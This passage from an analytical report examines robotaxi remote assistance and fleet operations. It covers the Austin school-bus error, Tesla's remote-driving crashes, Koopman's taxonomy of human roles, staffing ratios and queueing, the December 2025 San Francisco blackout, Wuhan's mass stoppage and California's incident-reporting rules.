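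The NTSB has released only preliminary information and has not determined the cause, so it's not yet clear why the assistant got the answer wrong. Markey's office raised the possibility of a slow connection. That explanation seems unlikely because the stop arms were still out when the car passed, so a picture a second or two old should have looked much the same.

We also don't know what the car would have done without the answer. Other Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses in Austin that school year, and the company had already issued a recall over the problem. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, so remote workers aren't the only ones who make this mistake.

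Still, the car had stopped correctly and drove on only after an assistant gave it false information. Unless it would have driven on anyway, this disproves the claim that a remote mistake cannot cause an unsafe act.

The red-light cases may be worse for the companies than the Austin case. In Austin the car seems to have had low confidence in what it detected, but a car waiting at an intersection should have a current view of the light from its own cameras. The ADS should have been able to catch an answer based on old video, but it entered the intersection. The 2024 case is almost three years old, though, and the software has changed a great deal since then.

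The companies could more plausibly make the weaker argument that the ADS will usually avoid hitting things it detects, even after bad advice. Other people would still be at risk, since the moped rider fell even though the car hit no one.

These cases don't show how often remote mistakes happen. Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week in early 2026, so a handful of known errors could mean either that assistants are very reliable or that most errors go unnoticed. The number of requests and the share that assistants answer wrongly would help show which is true, but the companies have published neither.

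### When remote staff drive

The companies' argument doesn't cover Tesla, because its staff sometimes drive the cars remotely. By October 2026, Tesla had reported to NHTSA five crashes that happened under remote control.

The earliest two of these crashes were in Austin, with a safety monitor on board and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025, the monitor requested help because the car would not move forward. A remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left, went up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, the monitor requested help with navigation, and a remote driver hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.

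In May 2026, a Tesla Robotaxi stopped on a dead-end street in Houston. It went onto a grassy slope while receiving remote support, then hit a tree stump at 2 mph as the remote driver continued to recover it. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* quotes Tesla calling the stump "hidden", but a person standing beside the car might have seen it.

Two more crashes followed in August, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. A car in Dallas touched a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph while squeezing past a concrete mixer, and one in Austin hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph. Tesla reported only property damage in the Houston crash and in both August crashes.

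We can't tell how often Tesla's remote takeovers end in a crash, because Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff take control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, stresses that all five remote takeovers in the data ended in a collision, but the data consist of crash reports, which would leave out takeovers that went well.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) found that five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crash reports describe remote driving, while none of the more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 do. Waymo and Zoox say their staff never drive the cars remotely, so this difference is expected, and it doesn't show that they handle stuck cars more safely overall. If remote advice isn't enough, a Waymo car may have to wait in the road for a crew or a police officer, which is also hazardous.

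The five crashes illustrate why remote driving is hard. In at least four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over, so the driver had to deal with a situation the ADS had already failed to handle. Koopman estimates that a driver who takes over in a difficult situation may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it, and says remote drivers also have poorer sound and video and can't feel the car move. Tesla's 10 mph limit reduces the damage a mistake can do, but it doesn't improve the remote driver's view.

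The reports also make Tesla's crash record harder to interpret. In all five, Tesla marked its automated driving system as engaged although a person was driving, and in two it did not identify a remote driver in the relevant field. Anyone counting crashes from the coded fields alone would attribute those two to the automated driving system.

### Koopman's six roles

Koopman thinks the argument over whether remote staff are drivers or assistants is a distraction. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* he sorts people by what they do and assigns safety duties to each role. His "operator" is an individual who controls a vehicle, not the company that runs the fleet. People can fill any of the roles on site or remotely. The table illustrates the roles with Koopman's examples and recent incidents.

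| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one part of the vehicle's motion | The remote drivers in Tesla's five crashes |
| Supervisor | Watches the vehicle and intervenes without waiting for a request | A safety driver behind the wheel |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan when the vehicle requests it | The assistant who answered "No" in Austin; an assistant who judges a traffic light |
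| Responder | Deals with an incident that the automation can't handle | The agent who helped after the Santa Monica collision |
| Standby | Stays alert and ready to take up another role | Waymo's assistants between requests |
| Maintainer | Charges, inspects, repairs and diagnoses the vehicle | Depot staff |

A supervisor must notice problems personally, while a decider can rely on the vehicle to send a request. If a fleet has only deciders, nobody will catch a hazard that the vehicle misses. When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, the company may have had plenty of deciders available but no supervisor.

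A decider becomes a responder when the question changes from "is that light red?" to "what do I do now?" One person can move between roles within minutes. In Houston, a Tesla employee started as a responder, helping with an incident, and was driving the car when it hit a stump.

The agent who called 911 after the Santa Monica collision was a responder. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the nine-year-old girl walked to the curb, but the car had stopped in its lane in a school zone. The agent therefore had to deal with the stopped car as well as a possible injury, and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police.

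Whether a car should move after a collision is one of the most serious decisions a responder can face. In the October 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, the car misjudged the kind of crash it was in and began to pull over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. It had alerted Cruise's remote center but did not wait for a reply, so the people who could have taken the responder's role had no chance to act.

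Waiting might not have saved the pedestrian from further injury. Koopman imagines a remote worker who tells the car to pull over and then misses the signs that it is dragging someone. To prevent that, the worker would need time to look, and either a view under the car or enough information about the moments before the crash to suspect that someone was there.

Waymo told Markey that an alert should reach its staff about 100 milliseconds after a collision, and that the ADS is built to pull over with or without their confirmation. In Santa Monica, however, the car seems to have stayed in its lane until the agent directed it to the curb. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain the difference. Leaving a damaged car in traffic can cause a second crash, so moving it without confirmation is sometimes right. But that holds only if the car can reliably tell whether anyone is underneath it.

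### Licenses, staff abroad and legal responsibility

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies that employs remote staff outside the United States. About half of its assistants work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. Those in the Philippines must have a Philippine driver's license, a clean driving record and good English, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places its cars drive. The agents who respond to collisions and deal with the police all work in the United States.

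Markey's office argues that anyone who influences a car on American roads should generally hold a US license. France is stricter, requiring anyone who performs any remote intervention to have authorization and a license for that category of vehicle, according to DGITM (2024), part of the French transport ministry.

The Austin incident is weak evidence against staff abroad, because the assistant who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan. Judging whether the signals were active also depends more on looking carefully at the picture than on knowing Texas law. A license requirement might help with other questions, such as whether a car may cross a double line to pass an obstruction.

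An assistant's fatigue may matter as much as where they learned to drive. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Waymo immediately withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. No company published error rates that would show which of these policies works best.

Koopman's main concern about staff abroad, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, is that if an assistant in another country gives advice that kills someone, American courts may be unable to reach that person. He doesn't expect people overseas to steer cars through American streets. In some states, such as Oklahoma, the law treats the ADS as responsible for traffic violations, and a computer can't pay damages or go to prison. Koopman concludes that nobody might be responsible.

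Victims could still bring a product liability claim against the company, arguing that its system was defective. The lawyer Gallun told Yoshida, in *Robotaxi’s Million Dollar Question*, that the companies prefer such claims to negligence claims. In a negligence case, a victim argues that someone failed to take reasonable care, which may be easier to show for a remote assistant who misread a traffic light than for a complex driving system. Gallun also said that where a statute names a remote driver as the vehicle's operator, traffic offenses and drunk-driving laws can apply to that person, and the employer can be liable too.

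Responsibility is therefore easier to assign for Tesla's crashes than for the Austin incident. A remote driver steered into the fence, so courts can judge that person much as they would someone in the driver's seat. In Austin, the assistant gave a wrong answer and the ADS acted on it, so the assistant and those responsible for the ADS could blame each other.

Koopman prefers to hold the manufacturer responsible whenever its system is driving, including when the system accepts bad advice. He opposes placing the main blame on remote assistants because a company could then use a low-paid employee to take the blame for a flawed design. Remote assistants would still need a driver's license and performance monitoring, and he wants states to require remote staff to work where the law can be enforced against them. If the manufacturer is responsible either way, a victim doesn't have to prove whether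 the assistant or the software made the mistake, and the company has a reason to reduce both kinds of error.

The United States has no federal standards for remote staff. Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). An investigation could draw on the companies' own records. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox told Markey that they log what their remote staff do, and May Mobility also records its assistants' screens.

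## How many vehicles one person can support, and what happens when many stop at once

None of the companies Senator Markey questioned would disclose how often their remote staff step in. The closest public substitute is the staffing ratio, the number of vehicles per remote worker on duty. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent.

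### What the ratio leaves out

Waymo's assistants only answer requests from its cars, so one person supporting 43 cars is not watching them all. The ratio of cars to assistants a company needs therefore depends on how often its cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. A company could run almost any ratio if it let its cars wait for answers.

The ratio also depends on whether the company counts all its operators or only those on duty. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo "employs 70 remote operators", but 70 is the number on duty at one time. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or at least 294 people on 40-hour weeks. The number of cars they support at one time is uncertain too, because 3,000 is the whole fleet, including cars that are charging or under repair.

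Two accurate counts of a fleet's staff can differ widely depending on who is included. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 workers for every vehicle. Cruise told CNBC that year that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The newspaper's figure covered operations staff in general, while Cruise counted only the people who answered the cars' requests.

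Cruise also said that its cars were receiving remote help 2% to 4% of the time. If all 70 of Waymo's agents were each helping a car at once, 2.3% of its fleet would be receiving help, which is within Cruise's range. The ratio of agents to cars therefore doesn't prove that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did. They probably do, because Waymo presumably keeps a good number of agents free, as Cruise seems to have done. But Waymo hasn't published how busy its agents are.

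Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles and have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. The post attributes the rule partly to safety and partly to worry about taxi drivers losing their jobs. To the extent that the rule was meant to protect jobs, it isn't evidence of how many cars one person can safely support.

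Waymo's ratio of 70 people to 3,000 vehicles rules out the idea that people secretly drive the cars. It doesn't show that requests for help are rare, although the same post cites it as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations "without requesting human input". Waymo's fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 400 miles every minute. If each answer took a minute, 70 people could handle a request every 6 miles or so. The ratio would be the same if requests came only once every 60 miles, but the 70 people would be idle most of the time.

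Idle assistants are also a reserve for times when many vehicles need help at once. A company can raise its ratio of vehicles to assistants by improving its cars or by cutting that reserve, and an outsider who sees only the ratio can't tell which it did.

### Helping several cars at the same moment

An assistant who can help only one car at a time may still support 43 cars if each one seldom needs help. When many cars need help at once, it matters whether the assistant can help two or three at the same time.

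In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide simulated cars through road works on a three-lane highway, using one monitor, a mouse and a keyboard. The participants were 24 years old on average and had no experience of remote control. Between one and four cars requested help at once, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through. The participant set each car's path, while the car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions.

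Each participant tried three ways of guiding the car. In path planning, the car proposed up to three routes and the participant chose one. In waypoint guidance, the participant clicked a series of points, which the software joined into a path. In trajectory guidance, the participant drew the path by dragging the mouse.

| Method | Reported workload (20-point scale, lower is better) | Usability score (out of 100) |
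|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 6.1 | 82 |
| Waypoint guidance | 8.0 | 65 |
| Trajectory guidance | 9.7 | 58 |

Participants missed more requests as the number of cars rose, and the gap between the methods widened. Drawing paths by hand went especially badly with four cars. Average reported workload across the three methods rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate.

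They also report that participants were most satisfied with two requests, which would make two the ideal number. But their figures seem to show that participants were more satisfied with one request, which scored −0.86 against 0.47 for two on a scale where lower is better.

Participants in the study were probably performing near their best. They were alert, worked in two-minute bursts and had no video delay. In path planning, at least one route was always good, whereas a real car that requests help may have no good route. Every request also came from the same kind of scene, while a real assistant might go from a blocked lane in Phoenix to a flooded street in Atlanta.

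A participant "handling" four cars could view two at once but control only one, so the others waited or continued along paths they already had. Switching quickly between cars doesn't add to a person's total attention, so it helps only when a car can do something useful between instructions. That worked on a long highway, but would work less well for a car that needs an answer before it can move at all.

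The alternative is to have people watch the vehicles and step in without being asked. In the HAVOC project, which Colley and colleagues describe, 15 participants monitored 10 automated trucks and had to assist in five events. They complained that they lacked the information to control a truck properly, such as a view all around it, and didn't know when it could drive itself again.

Watching even one vehicle is demanding. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University in England monitored a simulated car or drone through four camera views. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 meters per second, and participants reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. In some trials a vest vibrated on the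 side the danger was coming from, and in others the screens were off and participants had only the vest.

For the car, participants rated their awareness at 21.3 with the cameras alone and 23.7 with the vest alone. Their reported workload hardly changed, although with 18 people the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Participants reported lower awareness and more workload with drones than with the car in every condition.

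Oddly, people who could see nothing rated their awareness higher than people with four camera views did. Participants rated themselves, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores on this questionnaire tracked confidence more closely than knowledge. The vest also signaled where the hazards were. In a real control center, software would have to detect a hazard before the vest could vibrate.

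Each participant watched one vehicle at a time, so the study didn't measure how many cars a person could watch. It does give a reason to expect the number to be small, because people's attention drifts during long stretches of uneventful monitoring, and they must then give a rare hazard their full attention immediately.

### When cars ask faster than people can answer

In a fleet that relies on requests, one person can support many cars as long as the requests are spread out over time. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and don't describe any real company.

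Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road during an emergency. Each drives for 10 minutes, encounters something that triggers a request for help, and stops until it gets an answer. Each answer takes one person one minute, and 70 people are available.

If no car ever had to wait in line, each would complete a cycle of 10 minutes' driving and one minute's answer, so the fleet would send

$$\frac{1000}{10+1} \approx 91 \text{ requests a minute.}$$

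The staff can answer only 70. A queue forms, and the waiting lengthens each car's cycle until the cars ask only as fast as the staff can answer. If $R$ is the time a car spends stopped per request, including the answer, then

$$\frac{1000}{10+R} = 70, \quad \text{so} \quad R = \frac{1000}{70} - 10 \approx 4.3 \text{ minutes.}$$

When 70 cars stop each minute and each stays stopped for 4.3 minutes, about 300 are stopped at any moment. Of these, 70 are getting an answer and 230 are waiting for one.

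The next table changes one number at a time and assumes that requests arrive evenly. Real requests bunch together, so some vehicles in a fleet running close to its limit would have to wait even where the table shows no waiting.

| Case | Time stopped per request | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.3 minutes | 300 |
| Cars ask every 20 minutes of driving | 1 minute | 48 |
| 91 staff | 1 minute | 91 |
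| 770 cars on the road | 1 minute | 70 |
| Each answer takes 90 seconds | 11.4 minutes | 533 |

If the cars request help half as often, the number stopped falls by more than four-fifths, because demand drops to 48 requests a minute and the queue disappears. But if the scenes are confusing and each answer takes 90 seconds, more than half the fleet is stopped.

The row with 770 cars may be the most useful to a manager. A fleet of 770 and a fleet of 1,000 both have 700 cars driving at any moment, because 70 answers a minute can keep no more than 700 moving. Every car beyond 770 adds one more to the queue, so the manager of the larger fleet could take 230 cars off the road without reducing the amount of driving.

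That only helps if the operator acts quickly. Starting with no queue, the example fleet would have about 260 cars standing still after 20 minutes.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. When a Waymo car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross at a dark traffic signal, it waits for the answer.

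The timeline below draws on three accounts. In January, Waymo (2026) answered questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. The city's transportation agency (SFMTA) replied in February in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) includes text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

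| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | First signals go dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car then delays by 40 minutes |
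| 5:32 p.m. | The city tells operators to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue; a Waymo car blocks a fire crew there |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts Mawakana about the blocked fire truck |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up parking and recalling its cars |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives its largest volume of reports about stopped cars |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana tells Lurie that all the locations he reported are clear |

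Waymo's fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. With 829 cars in the area, the average was about two long stops per car. Some accounts mistakenly report the stops as 1,500 separate cars, including KQED's and the city transportation authority (SFCTA)'s summary of a March hearing, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved two cars. The city counted at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car, and thinks its count is too low because its staff were busy with the emergency.

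Waymo also cautions, fairly, that the 1,593 stops include cars in ordinary traffic jams or behind other stationary vehicles, so nobody outside the company can say how many of the stops blocked anything. To determine that, outsiders would need to know how long each car stood in a traffic lane, and where. Waymo declined to give supervisors the durations at the March hearing, and the city can't see the detailed reports because Waymo claims they are confidential.

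The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Blackouts cause traffic jams even without robotaxis, and the city acknowledges that it can't fully separate their effects from the blackout's. Emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than usual, but the large majority were unrelated to driverless vehicles.

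The ambulance delay is the most serious case. It is evidence of danger, but the city's filing doesn't record whether the patient was harmed.

### Why the queue formed

If each of the roughly 7,000 dark-signal crossings that day had needed a one-minute answer, and 70 people had been free to respond, each person would have spent 100 minutes answering. Spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., the requests would have taken about 15% of their time.

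So the number of dark signals can't explain the backlog by itself. Either the requests came in a burst, or answers took much longer than a minute, or far fewer people were free to answer. Waymo's account supports the first explanation, since the cars coped for five hours before requests surged at about 5 p.m. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the waiting times, so the other two may also have contributed.

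A stopped car can also cause other cars to stop. A Waymo car waiting at a junction holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other Waymo cars, and those may then send their own requests for help with the obstruction. The queueing example leaves this out, so it probably understates how quickly a real backlog grows in a dense city.

Waymo suspended rides 55 minutes after the surge began. The example supports Koopman's view that it should have acted sooner, because an operator that can't keep up with its cars' requests loses little by withdrawing cars. But suspending rides doesn't take cars off the street, since each one still has to reach a depot or a free curb, possibly through more junctions where the traffic lights are out. This may be why the city's reports peaked after the suspension. Mawakana told Lurie that, given the congestion, it might sometimes be best for the cars to pull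 over.

People trying to reach Waymo by phone also had to wait. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one person was on the line for 53 minutes. The staffing ratio for remote assistants excludes the people who answer this hotline and the crews who tow cars, although a blackout can overwhelm either group.

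The company had an earlier warning on June 8, 2025, when the city's emergency center was also activated and dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without an effective response. The problem was solved only after the mayor sent a text, as he did again in December. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

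### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It has also made the update it promised for regional power cuts. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said at the March hearing that with this update, cars that encounter dark signals in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

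Having cars send fewer requests was the strongest remedy in the queueing example, ahead of adding staff. But Waymo introduced the confirmations out of caution, and without them no person checks the car's decision. If the confirmations used to catch mistakes, some of those mistakes will now happen at the junction. Waymo reported that its cars crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident, but a person confirmed only some of those crossings, and the company hasn't published separate results for the two groups.

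Waymo's representatives couldn't tell supervisors how many people the company had added for surges. The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software, which might have kept the car off Grant Avenue. Sam Cooper, Waymo's program manager for incident response, wouldn't commit to that at the hearing.

The July 4 gridlock suggests that Waymo had prepared more for a repeat of December's blackout than for large disruptions in general. It doesn't test the blackout fix, because dark signals didn't cause it. Lurie responded by asking the state for standards on how driverless vehicles operate during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

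### Wuhan: when the cars share a fault

On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan because of a system failure. China later halted new permits.

"System failure" could mean a fault in Baidu's central software, a lost connection between that software and the cars, or an error in software that every car carried. A backup control center would help with a central fault, a second communications network with a lost connection, and a staged software release with an error in the cars' own software.

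In San Francisco the cars and the central software were working, but there weren't enough people to handle the cars' requests. More staff, fewer requests or withdrawing the cars earlier would each have reduced the number of stopped cars. None of these would have prevented the stop in Wuhan. Even China's old ratio of one person to three cars wouldn't have helped if the failure also cut those people off from the vehicles.

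In such a case, the number of people who can physically reach the cars limits recovery. Suppose an operator has 10 road crews and each needs 30 minutes to reach and move a car. Clearing 100 cars would take five hours, and longer if the stopped cars had jammed the roads the crews needed.

Halting new permits is reasonable while the cause is unclear because it keeps more vehicles from being exposed to the same fault, but a halt alone does nothing about the cars already on the road.

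### Is stopping a safe fallback?

Engineers have good reasons to make a car stop when it can't interpret a scene. A stationary car can't run into anyone, while a car whose ADS misreads a scene and continues can drive into closed freeway lanes, as happened in November. For a single car that can reach the curb, stopping is usually the best choice.

Smith, the legal scholar who wrote about the December jams, wants SAE's standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He says a vehicle that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver wouldn't, is arguably Level 3, not Level 4, because it depends on a person to get it out of trouble. Waymo could reply that nearly all of its cars drove on by themselves, though many may have done so only after an assistant answered, and the company says it can't always tell whether the answer was necessary.

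*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless vehicles causing problems by stopping or by misunderstanding people. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2024, several cars in Austin pulled over in bad weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In March 2026, a car in Austin obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The paper concludes that "stopping is not equivalent to safety" in complex, time-critical settings.

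Their examples show that stopping can do harm, but not how often it does, because the researchers looked for cases that went wrong and left out the stops that prevented a crash. At least one example also fits their argument badly. They describe the 2023 Cruise crash as a sudden stop that made things worse, but the car dragged the pedestrian because it started moving again.

The evidence from San Francisco and Wuhan suggests that stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car but a poor one when many cars in a fleet stop at once. If a single car blocks a lane, other drivers go around it and an assistant or a tow truck is free to help. When hundreds stop together, they all need the same assistants, phone lines and crews, and they block the streets those crews would use. The harm therefore probably grows faster than the number of stopped cars. It also falls mostly on people who never chose to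 ride in a driverless car, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.

Collision statistics wouldn't capture much of this. If a car delays an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anything, its operator's record shows the miles it drove and no crash.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both favor extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Size is a crude criterion, since 100 cars were enough to cause a major disruption in Wuhan. A large fleet that rarely needs help may also be less dangerous than a small one that often does. But size is easier to measure than how a fleet would behave in an earthquake.

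San Francisco has proposed requiring operators to write emergency plans scaled to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them, and test them in exercises, including on the road if a city requests it. Waymo told the commission that its rulemaking did not need to address the December outage because the company had already identified the improvements to make. That argument is less persuasive because the next emergency may not be a blackout, or may also disrupt phone service.

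Smith points out that the power cut could also have taken down the wireless networks. Assistants could not then have answered the cars, however many were on duty, and a central command to pull over would not have reached them. Cars that had already been told about the blackout could have kept crossing junctions with dark traffic lights unaided. The rest would have needed to get out of traffic without help, and an exercise with the connection switched off would show whether they can.

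## The operational signals a fleet produces

During San Francisco's blackout, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. If California's April 2026 rules had been in force, the company would have had to report at most 64 of them, the ones that ended with a person coming to move the car. Both counts are operational signals, but the reportable one leaves out most of the long stops that day.

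Signals differ in when they arise and who sees them. Some arise before anyone is harmed, and harm here includes a delayed ambulance as well as an injury. Others record the harm, or reach the company afterwards from outsiders.

| Signal | When it arises | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for remote help | Before harm | The company |
| Stop in a minimal risk condition | Before harm | The company, people nearby |
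| Hard braking | Usually before harm | The company; California's DMV during testing |
| Near miss | Before harm | The company, if its software flags the event; witnesses |
| System failure | Before harm | The company; the DMV if a person takes over |
| Immobilization | Before harm, or at harm if the car blocks someone | The company, the DMV, people stuck behind the car |
| Collision | At harm | The company, NHTSA, the DMV, and the public through NHTSA's data |
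| Police notice | After an apparent violation | The officer, the company, the DMV |
| Outside report | After the event | Whoever made the report, then the company or a regulator |

Most of the earliest signals are visible only to the company, so outsiders learn most about the events it has already failed to prevent.

### Signals that come before harm

Many requests for help from one junction suggest that the cars have trouble there, and a sudden rise across a city can be the first evidence of a blackout. But the ADS doesn't request help when it confidently misreads a scene, so requests don't reveal these errors. The rate of requests also depends on how uncertain the ADS must be before it requests help, so an update that raises this threshold can lower the rate without improving the driving.

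A stop in a minimal risk condition is a good sign about the car's self-monitoring, but it also indicates that the car met a situation it couldn't handle. The record doesn't show whether the stop was necessary, and it leaves out cases where a car should have stopped but kept driving.

Under California DMV rules, a stop counts as an immobilization only if a driverless car is in an active travel lane, can't continue driving, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes and then leaves on a remote assistant's advice apparently doesn't count. But the reporting form lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways a car might leave the lane, so two companies could reasonably count the same kind of event differently.

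The DMV counts braking as hard when the car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), at more than 5 meters per second squared, for at least half a second. That deceleration is about half the acceleration of gravity, much more than in an ordinary stop. The rule covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so a car that brakes hard for a child on a 25 mph street creates no report.

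Hard braking may mean the car reacted well to someone else's mistake, detected a hazard late, or braked for nothing. To help distinguish these, the company must report what kind of object the ADS detected, and one of the options is "no recognized object". Braking for nothing is dangerous because the driver behind may not expect it. NHTSA investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking after several rear-end collisions, according to the California State Assembly, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. Braking reports can't reveal hazards the ADS never detected, since the car doesn't brake for them.

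A near miss has no legal definition in these rules. Companies and researchers have to choose a threshold, and a common one is time to collision, the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction:

$$t = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

A car 20 meters from an obstacle and closing at 10 meters per second would hit it in two seconds at that speed. California's braking reports include both the distance and the closing speed, so the DMV could calculate the time to collision for each event. The reports would still omit near misses in which nobody braked hard, and cars that drove past construction workers in a closed lane at a constant speed. Showing that fewer near misses of a given kind lead to fewer crashes also requires separate evidence.

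California's rules define a system failure as a malfunction that stops the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. A company reports a failure when it causes a test driver to take over. The report gives a cause from a list that includes software, hardware, weather, construction and lost communications. The company must report the failure even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened without the takeover. Because a report requires someone in the car to take over, these reports largely stop when cars run without a safety driver.

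### Collisions, police notices and outside reports

A collision is the least ambiguous signal, because it usually leaves damage and often a second party with their own account. It shows that something went wrong but not whose fault it was. Collisions are also rare enough that a fleet may drive for a long time before its crash record reveals a new problem. (Comparing crash rates with those of human drivers raises further difficulties, which come later.)

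Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, police officers issue notices of noncompliance from July 1, 2026, although the Assembly's paper gives January 1. A notice is a valuable check because it comes from outside the company, but it is still an allegation. The number of notices depends on where officers are and whether they fill out the form, and a fleet could receive more simply because the police had learned how to issue them. If an officer hands over the notice during a traffic stop, the DMV relies on the company to pass it on.

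Outside reports include complaints, videos on social media, calls from fire crews and footage from cameras on school buses. In Austin, such cameras recorded Waymo cars passing buses that had their stop arms out. A bus camera doesn't rely on the ADS to detect a mistake, so it can catch ones that the car's own records miss. The footage can't show why the car passed, and it covers only buses that carry cameras. Calculating a violation rate would also require knowing how many times the cars met a stopped bus and waited.

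California's rules allow the DMV to require information from a company after a "credible report" from an agency or the public, including one on a public platform, such as a passer-by's video. The DMV can ask for the software version, camera footage and details of every other incident of the same type.

### What companies must report

The table compares California's requirements with the federal crash-reporting order. "Commercial service" means driverless cars operating under a deployment permit.

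| Signal | California, testing | California, commercial service | Federal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Same reports as the federal order | Same reports as the federal order | Serious ones within five days, others monthly |
| Immobilizations | Monthly | Quarterly | No |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No | No |
| System failures | Monthly, if a test driver takes over | No, except at Level 3 | No |
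| Miles driven | Monthly | Quarterly | No |
| Police notices | Within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | Within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | No |
| Requests for remote help | No | No | No |

California collects less information about a fleet's driving once the fleet carries paying passengers. A company must submit a year of braking reports when it first applies for a deployment permit, but it doesn't have to keep submitting them after deployment. This seems backwards, because commercial fleets drive far more miles and each software update can change how they brake. The California DMV presented hard braking as one of its new safety metrics without mentioning that the reports stop at deployment.

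The immobilization reports are more useful. They give the location, how many minutes the car was stopped, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or sat on rail tracks. They also note when several of a company's cars were stuck within 50 meters of one another. For immobilizations, at least, the DMV will therefore receive durations like those that Waymo withheld from San Francisco's supervisors. But companies can ask the DMV to keep details confidential as business information, so the public may not see them.

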